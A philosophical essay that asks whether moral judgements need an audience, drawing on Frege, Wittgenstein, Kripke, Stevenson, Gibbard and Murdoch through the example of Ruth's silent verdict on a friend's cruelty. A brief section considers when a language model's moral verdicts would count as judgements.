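# Whether moral judgement needs an audience, and when an AI's evaluations would count as moral judgements

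## What it means for a moral judgement to need an audience

A moral judgement, or ethical judgement, is the mental state or act of taking something to be right, wrong, good, bad, virtuous or vicious. People make moral judgements aloud, in courtrooms and in gossip, and also silently. Philosophers disagree about how much even silent judgements depend on other people, and the disagreement matters in practice now that AI systems produce evaluations of conduct on request.

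Here is an example of a silent moral judgement. Ruth is at dinner with friends, and one of them, Daniel, keeps imitating the waiter's stammer until the waiter stops coming to the table. Ruth says nothing, but on the bus home she concludes that Daniel acted cruelly. She never tells Daniel or anyone else, and ten years later she still thinks it.

Most people would say that Ruth made a moral judgement on that bus, even though she stayed silent. If they are right, a moral judgement doesn't need an audience in one sense. But "needs an audience" can mean at least half a dozen things, and Ruth's case rules out only one of them.

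### Judging and telling

Ruth never made a moral assertion, the public act of telling someone a moral judgement. The logician Gottlob Frege made a distinction that much later work follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, he separated entertaining a thought from judging it to be true, and took an assertion to be the outward sign of a judgement. Ruth could have entertained the thought that Daniel was cruel without deciding whether it was true. She could also have spoken the words without asserting them, as in "If Daniel was being cruel, someone should talk to him", which leaves open whether he was.

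Assertion can also occur without judgement. Another guest might tell Daniel that he behaved cruelly, not believing it but wanting to impress someone else at the party. An actor who speaks the same line on stage is only playing a man who asserts it, and nobody watching takes the actor himself to believe it. Still, assertion and judgement are connected. "Daniel was cruel, but I don't believe he was cruel" sounds self-defeating, although both halves could be true. G. E. Moore, who made this kind of sentence famous, thought that a speaker implies that she believes what she asserts. So people who hear an assertion normally presume that the speaker has made the judgement, though they don't presume that everyone who makes a judgement asserts it.

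Asserting may not always require a hearer. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, held that acts such as warning depend on "uptake", so I haven't warned you unless you heard and understood me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this less plausible for assertion. If Bill says that the station is closed, not noticing that Lisa has already left the room, he has failed to tell her anything, because telling requires a hearer, but he has arguably still asserted that the station is closed.

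Whether judgement explains assertion or the other way round is a separate dispute. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, in the translation on the Perseus Digital Library, Socrates describes thinking as the soul's conversation with itself, in which it both asks and answers, and an opinion as talk held "not with someone else, nor yet aloud, but in silence with oneself". Michael Dummett, a leading interpreter of Frege, reversed Frege's order of explanation. In a 1973 passage reproduced on the nLab, an online research wiki, he rejected the idea that assertion expresses an inner act, and called judgement "the interiorization of the external act of assertion". If Dummett is right, Ruth on the bus is doing in private something that people do first in public. Her ability to judge would then depend on a practice of asserting, but she still wouldn't need a listener on the bus. Whether judgement needs an audience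 is then a question of what sort of dependence this is.

### Three audiences and two kinds of need

An actual audience is the people who receive a judgement. A possible audience is the people who could receive and assess it, whether or not they ever do. An imagined audience is the people the judge only pictures, as when Ruth wonders what her grandmother would have thought of Daniel.

There are also two kinds of dependence on other people, causal and constitutive. Dependence is causal when someone needs others to acquire a capacity. Most swimmers needed someone to teach them, but once they can swim, they can do it alone. Dependence is constitutive when something needs other people to be what it is. A debt needs a creditor in this way, because owing money means owing it to someone.

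The sentence "Moral judgement is social" therefore makes a different claim about Ruth depending on which audience and which kind of need the speaker means.

| | Causal dependence | Constitutive dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual audience | Ruth can judge Daniel only because, as a child, she voiced verdicts and people answered back. | Ruth has made no judgement until somebody hears it. |
| Possible audience | Ruth became able to judge because she grew up knowing that anyone might challenge her. | Ruth's conclusion is a judgement only if somebody could understand and assess it. |
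| Imagined audience | Ruth became able to judge by practising how things look through other people's eyes. | Judging Daniel cruel partly consists in picturing how some onlooker would respond to him. |

Ruth makes a judgement without voicing it, so a judgement does not need an actual audience. The claim that it does is true only if "judgement" means assertion, and in that sense the claim is uninteresting.

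The constitutive claim about a possible audience is harder to assess, because "could" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading requires only that a person who spoke Ruth's language would understand her if she spoke up. Nearly any judgement that can be put into words would then qualify, including a castaway's. The strong reading requires somebody alive and in a position to assess her. In that case, the last person on Earth could not judge anything cruel, however clearly she remembered the people she had known. The weak reading is easy to accept but rules out very little, and the strong one needs a good argument.

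The constitutive claim about an imagined audience doesn't require any other person to exist. It is a claim about what goes on in one person's mind, and it is social only in a loose sense.

The causal claims are at least partly empirical, and there is some evidence on them. In a 2024 book, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that conversation created the pressure under which the capacity to judge emerged. By "judgement" he means holding and voicing a belief only when the evidence supports it well enough. *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse* (O'Madagain, 2026) summarises his story of two hunters who need each other to catch a deer. One says that the deer are in the valley, the other that they are on the mountain. They can't settle the matter, or catch anything, unless each learns to look for evidence and produce it. Speakers who expect such challenges begin to check their evidence before they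 speak.

O'Madagain and his colleagues tested part of this idea on children and great apes. In one version of the task, children of three and five got two clues in a row about where a marble was. When the clues conflicted, the three-year-olds systematically failed to look again and went with whatever they had seen last. In another version, the child got one clue and a partner got a conflicting one. Children who saw the partner choose the other place were significantly more likely to seek more evidence than children facing the conflict alone, which fits Pettit's account. The apes, by contrast, rechecked when their own two clues conflicted and mostly ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that there may be both a social and a non-social route to this capacity.

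Judging that someone is cruel is very different from finding a marble, and the experiments don't show that moral judgement works in the same way. They do cast doubt on the general claim that no creature could come to weigh evidence except through conversation. Even if Pettit were right about every step, he would have explained only how people like Ruth became able to judge. That wouldn't show that she needed a listener on the bus, so her silence there is no objection to his account.

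Causal and constitutive dependence can overlap. A sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, and identical damage from a lamp is not a sunburn, so the cause is part of what makes a burn a sunburn. Someone could hold that moral judgement is similar, and that only a creature with a past among other people can make moral judgements. This would be a constitutive claim about causal history, and it needs a defence beyond the observation that humans learn morality from each other.

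### Cruel and wrong

Ruth concluded that Daniel was cruel. She might also have concluded that he did wrong, which is a different judgement. A moral obligation is something morality requires, so failing to do it is wrong. Obligation is narrower than what is good, admirable or advisable. If Ruth had gone to the kitchen afterwards to apologise to the waiter, that would have been kind, but many people would deny that she did wrong by going home. Calling the apology kind or Daniel cruel is a judgement of goodness or character, and only judgements of obligation concern what Daniel had to do or not do.

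Obligation seems to involve other people more directly, through the reactive attitudes. These are attitudes such as resentment, indignation and guilt, by which people hold others or themselves responsible. The waiter may resent Daniel, Ruth may be indignant on the waiter's behalf, and Daniel may one day feel guilty.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard built these attitudes into the meaning of "wrong". In his 1990 analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes it, an act is wrong if it violates standards that an agent would, other things equal, be blameworthy for violating deliberately or negligently in a normal state of mind. An agent is blameworthy if it would be rational for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him. So when Ruth judges that Daniel did wrong, she is thinking partly about other people's feelings.

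But the people whose resentment would make sense are not thereby an audience for Ruth's thought. Their resentment would be a response to Daniel's act, and they may never learn that Ruth has a view of it. They don't have to feel any resentment, either; the waiter may be too tired to care. A judgement can be about how others may respond without needing others to receive it. Accountability theories, on which calling an act wrong involves a demand that someone has the authority to make, would tie obligation more tightly to other people. Even if these theories are right, they may not apply to judgements that use "cruel", "generous" or "admirable".

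### Belief, attitude and motive

What Ruth's silent state needs also depends on what sort of state it is.

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Some cognitivists, called error theorists, think none of these beliefs are true, because they attribute moral properties to things and nothing has such properties. If Ruth's conclusion is a belief, it seems to need a hearer no more than her belief that the bus is late does. The belief may still be about other people. Some cognitivists equate being right with being approved of by the members of one's society. On this view, when Ruth thinks Daniel's conduct is wrong, she believes that the members of her society disapprove of it. She can hold that belief, and be correct, without telling anyone.

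Expressivism is the view that moral judgements are attitudes of approval, disapproval or norm acceptance, and that moral sentences serve to express them. Emotivists, who held an early version, compared calling someone virtuous to cheering for him. In Gibbard's version, the attitude is acceptance of a system of norms, which are rules that sort actions into forbidden, permitted and required. Despite the view's name, these attitudes do not need an audience, since Ruth can disapprove of Daniel without saying anything. Some emotivists thought that moral words also serve to stir up similar feelings in listeners, but that is a claim about what the words do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people ordinarily attribute moral judgements even to those who are silent, so a theory that begins with speech must also explain what state a silent person is in. R. M. Hare, who took moral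 sentences to be a kind of universal prescription, suggested that this state is acceptance of such a prescription, and that accepting it sincerely partly consists in being disposed to act on it.

Hare's suggestion leads to motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily involves some motivation not to do it. The motivation can be weak, and other desires, depression or weakness of will can defeat it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) notes. Externalists reply that judgement and motivation usually go together only because most people also want to be moral. They point to the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements but is wholly indifferent to them. Internalists answer that the amoralist either hasn't grasped the moral concepts or is speaking insincerely, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the court that his act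 was "wrong" because he hopes for a shorter sentence. If internalism is true, Ruth's judgement ought to affect her own conduct, perhaps by making her reluctant to join in the next time someone does an impression. That reluctance would be a sign that her judgement was sincere, even if she never voiced it.

### A sentence from a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can produce the sentence that expresses a moral judgement, but it is unclear whether the model has made one. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, in which a great many people call things cruel. People or other models then score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Many models also write out a stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. If such a model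 is given the story of the dinner and asked about Daniel, it will very probably reply that he was cruel. Different processes could produce that reply. The model may be continuing the story as most human writers would, or giving the sort of answer that earned high scores. Or it may have an internal state that registers the waiter's humiliation, and that would change if the waiter turned out to be Daniel's brother and in on the joke. A chain of thought that mentions humiliation doesn't settle which process is at work, because the same training shaped that text too. The training history doesn't rule out a judgement either, since Ruth also learned the word "cruel" from other people and met with approval for using it well. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to test the model's moral competence rather than its wording, by changing the facts of the story and checking whether the verdict changes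 for the right reasons.

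## Whether moral words need other speakers to have a meaning

Ruth learned the word "cruel" from other people, but philosophers disagree about whether a word can mean anything unless other speakers share it, or at least could share it. If it can't, then even her silent verdict on the bus depends on other people, because it depends on the words or concepts in it. The best-known argument on this question is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), but it is about words for sensations, and how it applies to moral words takes some working out.

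### The diary

In §243, Wittgenstein first imagines people who speak only to themselves as they work, and he accepts that an explorer who watched and listened might manage to translate them. He then asks about a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* points out that a diary in a secret code wouldn't qualify, because somebody could in principle crack the code. Ruth's silence about Daniel doesn't make her language private in this sense either, because everyone at the table would have understood her if she had spoken.

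Our ordinary words for sensations aren't private in this sense. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use in place of crying. The word "pain" is therefore connected from the start with things that other people can see. To describe a private language, Wittgenstein has to remove those connections and imagine someone who simply has a sensation and names it.

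In §258 a man tries to do this. To record a certain sensation, he writes "S" in a calendar on every day that he has it. He can't put a definition of "S" into words, since other people could then understand it. Instead he concentrates on the sensation while he writes the sign, as if pointing to it inwardly. This is meant to make him remember the connection correctly in future. But on each later day he has nothing to go by except his impression that this is the same sensation again. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", Wittgenstein writes, and he concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

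Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A sign has a meaning only if some uses of it would be correct and others incorrect. (The reconstruction in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* calls this unobjectionable: without it, "table" would be a squiggle.)
2. So using "S" correctly must differ from merely thinking that one has used it correctly.
3. In the diary, nothing fixes which uses are correct except how each one strikes the diarist.
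4. So the difference disappears, and "S" has no meaning, even for him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the problem on the day the man names his sensation, before he has anything to remember. Many readers have instead taken it for a worry about bad memory, and have replied that people also misremember trees and telephone numbers but can still talk about them. Suppose the man writes "S" on Monday and again on Thursday. If "S" on Thursday means whatever he is feeling now, he has only redefined the sign, and what he wrote can't be false. If it means the sort of sensation he had on Monday, then something on Monday must have settled which sort that was. If nothing did, remembering Monday can't supply the missing standard. Wittgenstein compares relying on memory in this way to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

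In §270, Wittgenstein then imagines that the diarist discovers that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. The entry now has a use, since he can report his blood pressure without an instrument. But anyone could learn that use, so the sign is no longer private, and it no longer matters whether he really had the same inner sensation each time.

Suppose that Ruth writes "W" in a diary whenever the thought of certain acts gives her a peculiar chill, and that "W" stands only for the chill. If the private language argument is sound, "W" means nothing, like "S". Now suppose that the "W"s regularly turn up when somebody humiliates a weaker person. A friend who found the diary could work out when to expect a "W" and could tell Ruth that she had missed one. "Cruel" and "wrong" are like this second "W", because they apply to things that people do in front of witnesses.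 The argument therefore counts only against the view that "wrong" gets its meaning from a feeling that no one else could ever identify, not against silent moral judgement. Christine Korsgaard has adapted the argument to reasons, which she thinks must be shareable, while Iris Murdoch denied that public rules settle what a moral word can come to mean to someone who reflects on it.

### Plus, quus and "wrong"

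Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem that does apply to public words. Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, but many scholars think Wittgenstein would have disowned it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains the problem in detail.

Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His claim is that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which he writes as ⊕:

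x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every addition you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if so, some fact about you should make it false, and Kripke's challenge is to say what that fact is. That fact must also explain why 125 is the answer you *ought* to give. Gibbard, in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, takes this "ought" to be central. On his view, the meaning of "plus" is tied to how we ought to use the word, a feature it shares with ethical concepts.

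You might reply that you were following an instruction: to add two numbers, count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all. The sceptic will say that by "count" you meant "quount", which differs from counting just where the sceptic's function differs from addition. You might reply instead that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke has three objections to this. First, your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for you to add before you die, so your dispositions also fit a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry is adding badly, but if her dispositions fix what she means, she is performing some other operation perfectly. Third, facts about what you would say don't establish what you should say. Kripke thought nearly all the objections came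 down to this one.

Suppose Ruth, who judges alone, has silently called forty acts of mockery wrong over the years, and the victim noticed every time. Then she hears that Daniel used to do impressions of an old teacher, who died without finding out. If Ruth has been using "wrong" for any show of contempt, Daniel did wrong. But she may have been using it to mean "quong", which covers contempt only when its target learns of it, and then the word doesn't apply to what Daniel did. Both meanings fit all forty verdicts. She may say she was following the principle that it is wrong to degrade people, but "degrade" can be read in the same two ways. Her dispositions don't help much either. If she lets charming people off, we would like to say that she is biased and misapplies her own word. But if "wrong" means whatever she is disposed to call wrong, she applies it correctly when she excuses them.

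The parallel with arithmetic isn't perfect, because two people who both mean addition will agree on 125 once they have checked their working, while two people who mean the same thing by "wrong" might never agree about the old teacher. So perhaps Ruth's past use of the word never settled his case and didn't have to. She must now think about whether unnoticed contempt is wrong, which is a moral question rather than one about what she used to mean.

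I think that is the right thing to say about the teacher, but the sceptic can choose a stranger rival meaning, such as that of a word that applies to everything we call wrong until the end of this year, and afterwards only to things done on Tuesdays. Somebody who went on in that way would have stopped using the moral word, rather than reached a surprising moral conclusion. The sceptic can still ask what makes it true now that Ruth isn't already using that other word.

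Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up looking for the fact and asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus". His answer is that they are entitled to when her answers agree with theirs often enough. For example, when a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five, neither has reason to doubt what the other means by "five". This test requires more than one person. If we consider someone by herself, we can say only that she answers as she is inclined to, and, as with the diarist, whatever seems right to her is right.

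Applied crudely to morals, this would mean that "wrong" applies to an act just when most speakers are inclined to apply it. The first person in a slave-owning society to call slavery wrong would then have misused the word. Wittgenstein leaves room for a better view. In §241 he denies that human agreement decides what is true, and distinguishes agreement in opinions from agreement in language, although he adds in §242 that a shared language also takes some agreement in judgements. The abolitionist's neighbours could tell that she was talking about wrongness because she agreed with them about many other wrongs, such as betraying a friend or torturing a child for fun. On this view, other speakers may help to fix what she is talking about, but she doesn't need their approval for each judgement.

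### Robinson Crusoe

Philosophers disagree about whether those other speakers have to exist. On the community view, following a rule, and so meaning something by a word, requires actual fellow speakers. On the rival view, possible speakers are enough. Philosophers usually argue about this using the example of Robinson Crusoe. The hard case is a Crusoe who has been alone since infancy and devises signs for his own use. Defoe's Crusoe doesn't test either view, because he grew up in York and took his English to the island.

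A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees debated the case in 1954. Ayer thought such a Crusoe could name the birds on his island and could get a name wrong, for instance by mistaking a passing bird for a kind he had already named, an error he could have caught by looking more closely. Ayer went further and defended words for private sensations. He argued that every check has to end with somebody simply recognising something. This includes checks that involve other people, since I have to recognise what they say. Rhees replied that making the same mark whenever the same thing appears isn't yet using a word with a meaning. He thought the difference between correct and incorrect use belongs to a language that people share.

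Ayer's point about the birds seems to me much stronger than his point about the sensations, because Crusoe can look at a bird again, while the man with the calendar has no comparable way to check his sensations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, the lifelong Crusoe lives in a world independent of his impressions of it, so there are things for him to remember or forget. If he notches the bushes with poisonous berries and then falls ill after eating from an unnotched one, he learns without being told that he missed one.

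The later dispute between Norman Malcolm and Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker was partly about what Wittgenstein himself believed. Malcolm defended the community view, which has some support in the text. Wittgenstein calls obeying a rule a custom and an institution, and denies in §202 that anyone can obey a rule "privately". Baker and Hacker answered that a practice requires repetition but doesn't require other people. In §199 Wittgenstein rules out a rule that someone obeyed on only one *occasion*, and in their words "nothing in this discussion involves any commitment to a multiplicity of agents". The people in §243 who speak only in monologue also fit their reading better. John Canfield has suggested that the two sides don't really conflict. Chess is essentially a game for two, yet a person can play it against herself, provided that this isn't the standard case. Language might be essentially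 social in the same way and still allow for an occasional solitary speaker like Crusoe.

Simon Blackburn pointed out a serious problem with the community view, whether or not Wittgenstein held it. A community's dispositions are as finite as an individual's. The combined answers of everyone who has ever lived are consistent with a rule that departs from addition at numbers nobody will reach. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right for him, the same is true of the whole community. Adding people gives each of them someone to disagree with, but it doesn't produce a fact about which rule they are following. Blackburn also saw no reason why Crusoe couldn't deal with his past self, through the signs he left behind, much as a member of a community deals with her neighbours.

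Someone can accept most of Kripke's argument and still resist the community view. Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, agrees that dispositions can't determine what someone means by a word, but argues for a solution that doesn't favour a community's standards over an individual's. He also notes that we credit people with a concept however many errors they make, as long as they can come to recognise them. Ruth could meet that condition alone by rereading twenty years of notebooks, noticing how often she had excused charming people, and concluding that she had been unfair by her own standards.

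Suppose Ruth coins a word, "plinning", for being kind to people only when others are watching, and uses it in her head for years without telling anyone. If possible speakers are enough, "plinning" has a meaning, because she could easily teach it to a friend. This is the weak reading of a possible audience, and it would also cover the last person on Earth.

Most versions of the community view give the same answer for Ruth, because she builds the new word out of English ones and learned among other people what it is to apply a word correctly. Only a very strict version, which requires each word to have more than one user, would make "plinning" meaningless until she shared it. Kripke didn't hold that version. He allowed that we can say a physically isolated person follows rules, as long as we apply our community's tests to him. He was arguing against the idea that facts about the individual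 alone could make him a rule-follower.

The two views differ on the lifelong Crusoe, but on either one he would have few moral words. He could have a word for green things and perhaps a way of adding. It is harder to see what he would use "cruel" for, except his treatment of the goats, and he would have no occasion to think that somebody had broken a promise. But this is because he has so little to judge, and it doesn't show that a moral word needs a second user.

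### "Do so as well"

Some theories give hearers a more direct part in the meaning of moral words, explaining a moral word by how it influences the people who hear it. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson wrote that the major use of ethical judgements is "not to indicate facts, but to create an influence". He compared earlier views to describing a desert and his own to irrigating it. His example is a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If the man meant only that he approved of war, he would have no need to insist, since everyone would believe him at once. If he meant that most people approved of it, he would have to back down when a poll went against him. Instead, he would probably insist all the harder, because there would be more minds to change.

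In his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson analysed "This is good" as "I approve of this; do so as well", a working model that he knew was rough. The first half reports the speaker's attitude, and the second is a command to share it. In 1937 he had already objected to a version with "like" in place of "approve", because an order appeals to the hearer's conscious effort and nobody can like something just by trying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he also worried that the command made moral discussion sound like an effort to convert people, when speakers are often willing to change their own minds. Allan notes in *A Defence of Emotivism* that Stevenson later withdrew this pattern of analysis, and gives a softer formula on which "good" expresses the speaker's approval and invites, "so to speak", the hearer's.

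On this model, when Ruth thinks on the bus that what Daniel did was wrong, her thought means "I disapprove of what Daniel did; do so as well." But no one is listening, and she isn't rehearsing a speech. If "do so as well" is part of what "wrong" means, then either her thought is incomplete or she is giving an instruction to no one.

One answer, which Stevenson gave in 1944, is that a person who deliberates alone is in something like a disagreement with herself. That fits Ruth if she is half inclined to excuse Daniel because he had been drinking, but not if she has made up her mind, has nobody left to persuade, and still thinks ten years later that he behaved badly. Stevenson later regretted having said so little about personal deliberation.

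Stevenson's theory of meaning suggests a better answer. It treats a word's emotive meaning as a tendency to express and arouse attitudes, which the word acquires through the history of its use. He compared this tendency to coffee's power to stimulate. Coffee keeps that power in a sealed jar, and "wrong" could likewise keep its emotive meaning in a thought that influences nobody. This removes the need for a hearer on the bus, but the meaning still depends on a history of speakers and hearers. "Plinning" has no such history, because Ruth has never used it on anyone, yet she can condemn people with it as firmly as with any ordinary word. A defender of Stevenson could reply that her own private use is history enough, but then the meaning would no longer depend on influencing other people.

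R. M. Hare and J. O. Urmson objected instead that Stevenson had confused what people do *in* saying something with what they try to bring about *by* saying it. Suppose an aunt knows her nephew admires whatever she condemns, and she tells him that shoplifting is wrong, hoping he will take it up. Her sentence still means that shoplifting is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this objection because Stevenson tied meaning to a word's stable tendencies, not to a speaker's purpose on a particular occasion. That seems fair to Stevenson, but the example does show that trying to spread disapproval is not part of what makes a remark a moral condemnation.

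That leaves the theory with only the attitude, which Ruth can have in silence. But she also disapproves of Daniel's shirts, so disapproval alone doesn't make a judgement moral. Feelings also fade, and Brand Blanshard objected that someone can call an animal's suffering bad with great feeling one week and with almost none the next, and mean the same thing both times.

### Norms for guilt and anger

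Gibbard's theory deals with both difficulties. According to his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, someone who judges an act wrong accepts norms about feelings. Moral Apologetics' *Summary of John Hare's God's Call (Part 8)* describes these norms as impartially prescribing guilt for the agent and resentment or anger for others. So Ruth can judge Daniel's act wrong without being angry on the bus or ten years later, as long as she accepts norms that warrant anger at him and guilt on his part. She accepts no such norms about shirts. Gibbard treats other evaluative words the same way. To call an act admirable, for example, is to say that admiring it is warranted.

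Acceptance also explains how people reason with moral words better than influence does. Suppose Ruth thinks, "If what Daniel did was wrong, then laughing along was wrong too." She isn't yet condemning anyone, so the word "wrong" can't be expressing disapproval there. Gibbard's solution uses pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a complete way the facts might be and n is a complete system of norms. A judgement rules out some of these pairs. Ruth's conditional rules out every pair in which n, applied to the facts in w, condemns Daniel's imitation but not the laughter. If she then decides that Daniel did wrong, she also rules out the pairs in which n doesn't condemn the imitation. In every remaining pair, n condemns both, so she is committed to thinking that the laughter was wrong, including her own if she laughed. She can do all of this reasoning without saying a word.

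Other people still have a role in Gibbard's theory. He thought that accepting a norm partly consists in a disposition to avow it when people freely discuss what to do and how to feel, and that the capacity to accept norms helped our ancestors to coordinate. The second claim is causal, while the first is constitutive but requires only a disposition. Just as a glass can be fragile and never break, Ruth can be ready to speak up about Daniel and never get the chance.

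A more worrying objection is that the account may be circular. On one view of the emotions, guilt already contains the thought that one has done something wrong. If so, we can't explain "wrong" by saying that guilt is in order, because we would already need to understand "wrong" to understand guilt. Nye also explains moral judgements through fitting emotions in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, and he expects this objection to be perhaps the greatest initial source of opposition to his approach. Gibbard's followers therefore need to identify guilt and anger without mentioning wrongness, perhaps by what typically causes them and what they move people to do.

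In Gibbard's sense of "wrong", people need the idea of other people to think that something is wrong, but they don't need to have met any. Thinking so involves accepting norms for other people's anger. A lifelong Crusoe who had never formed the idea of another person couldn't accept such norms, even if he had words for other things, such as birds.

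## Moral judgements that are never expressed

Ruth said nothing about Daniel, but her verdict may have shown in other ways, such as a cool goodbye or a large tip for the waiter. *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, describes a change of moral judgement that doesn't show at all. The essay appeared in The Yale Review in 1964 and in her book *The Sovereignty of Good* in 1970.

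### The mother-in-law

A mother, whom Murdoch calls M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She grants that her daughter-in-law, D, is good-hearted, but finds her unpolished, over-familiar, tiresomely juvenile and sometimes rude, and dislikes her accent and clothes. But M is a "correct" person, and from the beginning she behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show.

M could have kept this picture of D for the rest of her life. Instead she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly a snob and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than childish.

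Murdoch sets up the example so that nothing outward changes when M's view of D does. M's manners were faultless to start with, so they can't improve. Murdoch also suggests imagining that the young couple have emigrated, or that D is dead. If D is dead, she can't have grown more polished, and M can't have begun to smile at her more warmly. M might still treat other people differently, since a woman who has caught herself being a snob might be kinder to the next brash young person she meets. But if M died on the evening she finished thinking about D, it would still be true that she had come to see D more fairly.

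Murdoch concludes that M has been morally active throughout, and that what M did was worth doing in itself. Murdoch calls it "attention", a word she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and describes it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Attention is the effort to see someone as she really is, despite jealousy and the pleasures of caricature. When M was mentally collecting examples of D's bad manners, she was looking at D but not attending to her in this sense; Murdoch keeps "looking" as the neutral word. Murdoch thinks that people make this effort, or fail to make it, all day long. By the time they face an explicit choice, how they see the situation has usually settled most of what they will choose.

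The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* extends the point to responses such as amusement, which isn't always something we do. If we are amused when someone makes fun of a disabled person, that reflects on us morally. A guest at Ruth's table who kept a straight face but privately enjoyed Daniel's imitation would be open to criticism for it, even if no one ever found out.

### Shadows of acts

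Murdoch was attacking a view she found in several philosophers of her time, most fully in Stuart Hampshire's *Thought and Action* (1959). Hampshire held that an act has to bring about a recognisable change in the world, and that a thought is definite only if observers could identify it from different points of view. He called it a shadowy assent when someone silently assents to something without having been asked a question.

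Murdoch reconstructs the reasoning behind this view, starting with how people learn words for mental acts. A child learns "decide" from people who say that they have decided to go, and then go. On this view, the child has then learned the whole concept, and doesn't find out later that the word really stands for an inner event. So to know whether a man has decided, we look at what he says and does. If he packed his bags but was hit by a falling brick before he could leave, he had decided to go. If he tells himself he will go but stays at home every time he has the chance, he hasn't decided. An inner episode counts as part of a decision only because of the outward conduct that goes with it. Proponents of this view drew on Wittgenstein, but Murdoch points out that he didn't draw these conclusions about morality himself.

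M's outward conduct stays the same throughout, so her new thoughts don't reflect any new conduct. A follower of Hampshire could say that these thoughts are only phrases and pictures passing through her mind, like a daydream. Or he could replace the inner change with a claim about what M would say, so that "M has changed her mind" means only that if she spoke her mind about D today, she wouldn't say what she would have said three years earlier.

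Murdoch replies that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in the meantime. Suppose that a bang on the head had left M thinking well of D. She would praise D just as the M who struggled for months with her jealousy would, but she wouldn't have done anything to become fairer. This seems a good reply about M's activity but a weaker one about her judgement, because both versions of M judge that D is refreshingly simple, and being disposed to say so may be a large part of judging it. But the analysis has another problem. M is so polite that she would have praised D three years ago too. What she would say has changed only if we mean what she would say sincerely, and this assumes that she already has an opinion to express.

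M's opinion is private only because she keeps it secret. She could have told her sister all of it in ordinary English words such as "vulgar" and "spontaneous". So the example doesn't conflict with the argument against a private language, much of which Murdoch accepts.

### Courage at forty

Murdoch also makes a more ambitious claim, that there are two senses of knowing what a word means. In one sense, anybody who speaks ordinary English knows what "courage" means. In the other, a person's understanding can deepen for decades, so that her image of courage at forty differs from the one she had at twenty. Suppose that at twenty she thinks of soldiers and mountaineers. At forty, after watching her father nurse her mother through a long illness, she sees courage in what she had taken for mere patience. She used the word competently at both ages, but her later understanding depends on her own history,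 and Murdoch thinks that such understanding moves into "increasing privacy". Murdoch thinks reasons can be private in a similar way. Someone who says "I can't explain. You'd have to know her" may have a good reason that only a few people could appreciate.

In *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, Kieran Setiya reads Murdoch as an internalist and uses the two senses to explain how someone can apply a moral word correctly and be unmoved. On his reading, that person knows the word only in the ordinary sense, and the deeper understanding would bring some motivation.

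One objection is that M cannot tell whether her concepts are deepening or drifting. Murdoch says that M might be moved by reluctance to think her son had made a mistake, and that some onlookers might say she was deluding herself. In the example the onlookers are wrong, but only because Murdoch stipulates it. If M instead came, over the years, to count everything D did as "spontaneous", even opening other people's letters, she would feel that she understood the word better than ever. She would be in much the same position as Wittgenstein's diarist, for whom whatever seems right is right.

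Murdoch concedes that M can always be wrong, which is partly why she calls M's task endless. She also allows that public rules still apply to private reflection. A man who asks himself whether what he feels is repentance has to follow some of those rules, or he would be asking about something else. She thinks M could get help from someone who knew D and whose way of thinking M could follow, much as an art critic can help people standing in front of the same picture. She was also aware of the moral danger of a specialised, esoteric language.

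With these concessions, the claim is plausible but more modest. M's grasp of "spontaneous" may depend a great deal on experiences she shares with nobody. But if her grasp is *better*, and not just different, someone else who had known D well could have come to see what M sees. That person could also have told M that opening other people's letters isn't spontaneity.

### Blame without a listener

Unlike M, who ends up thinking well of D, Ruth condemns Daniel. Some philosophers hold that condemnation is communicative by nature. Michael McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), treats blame as a contribution to a moral conversation with the wrongdoer. On this kind of view, blaming is basically like asking the wrongdoer "How could you?" and expecting an answer.

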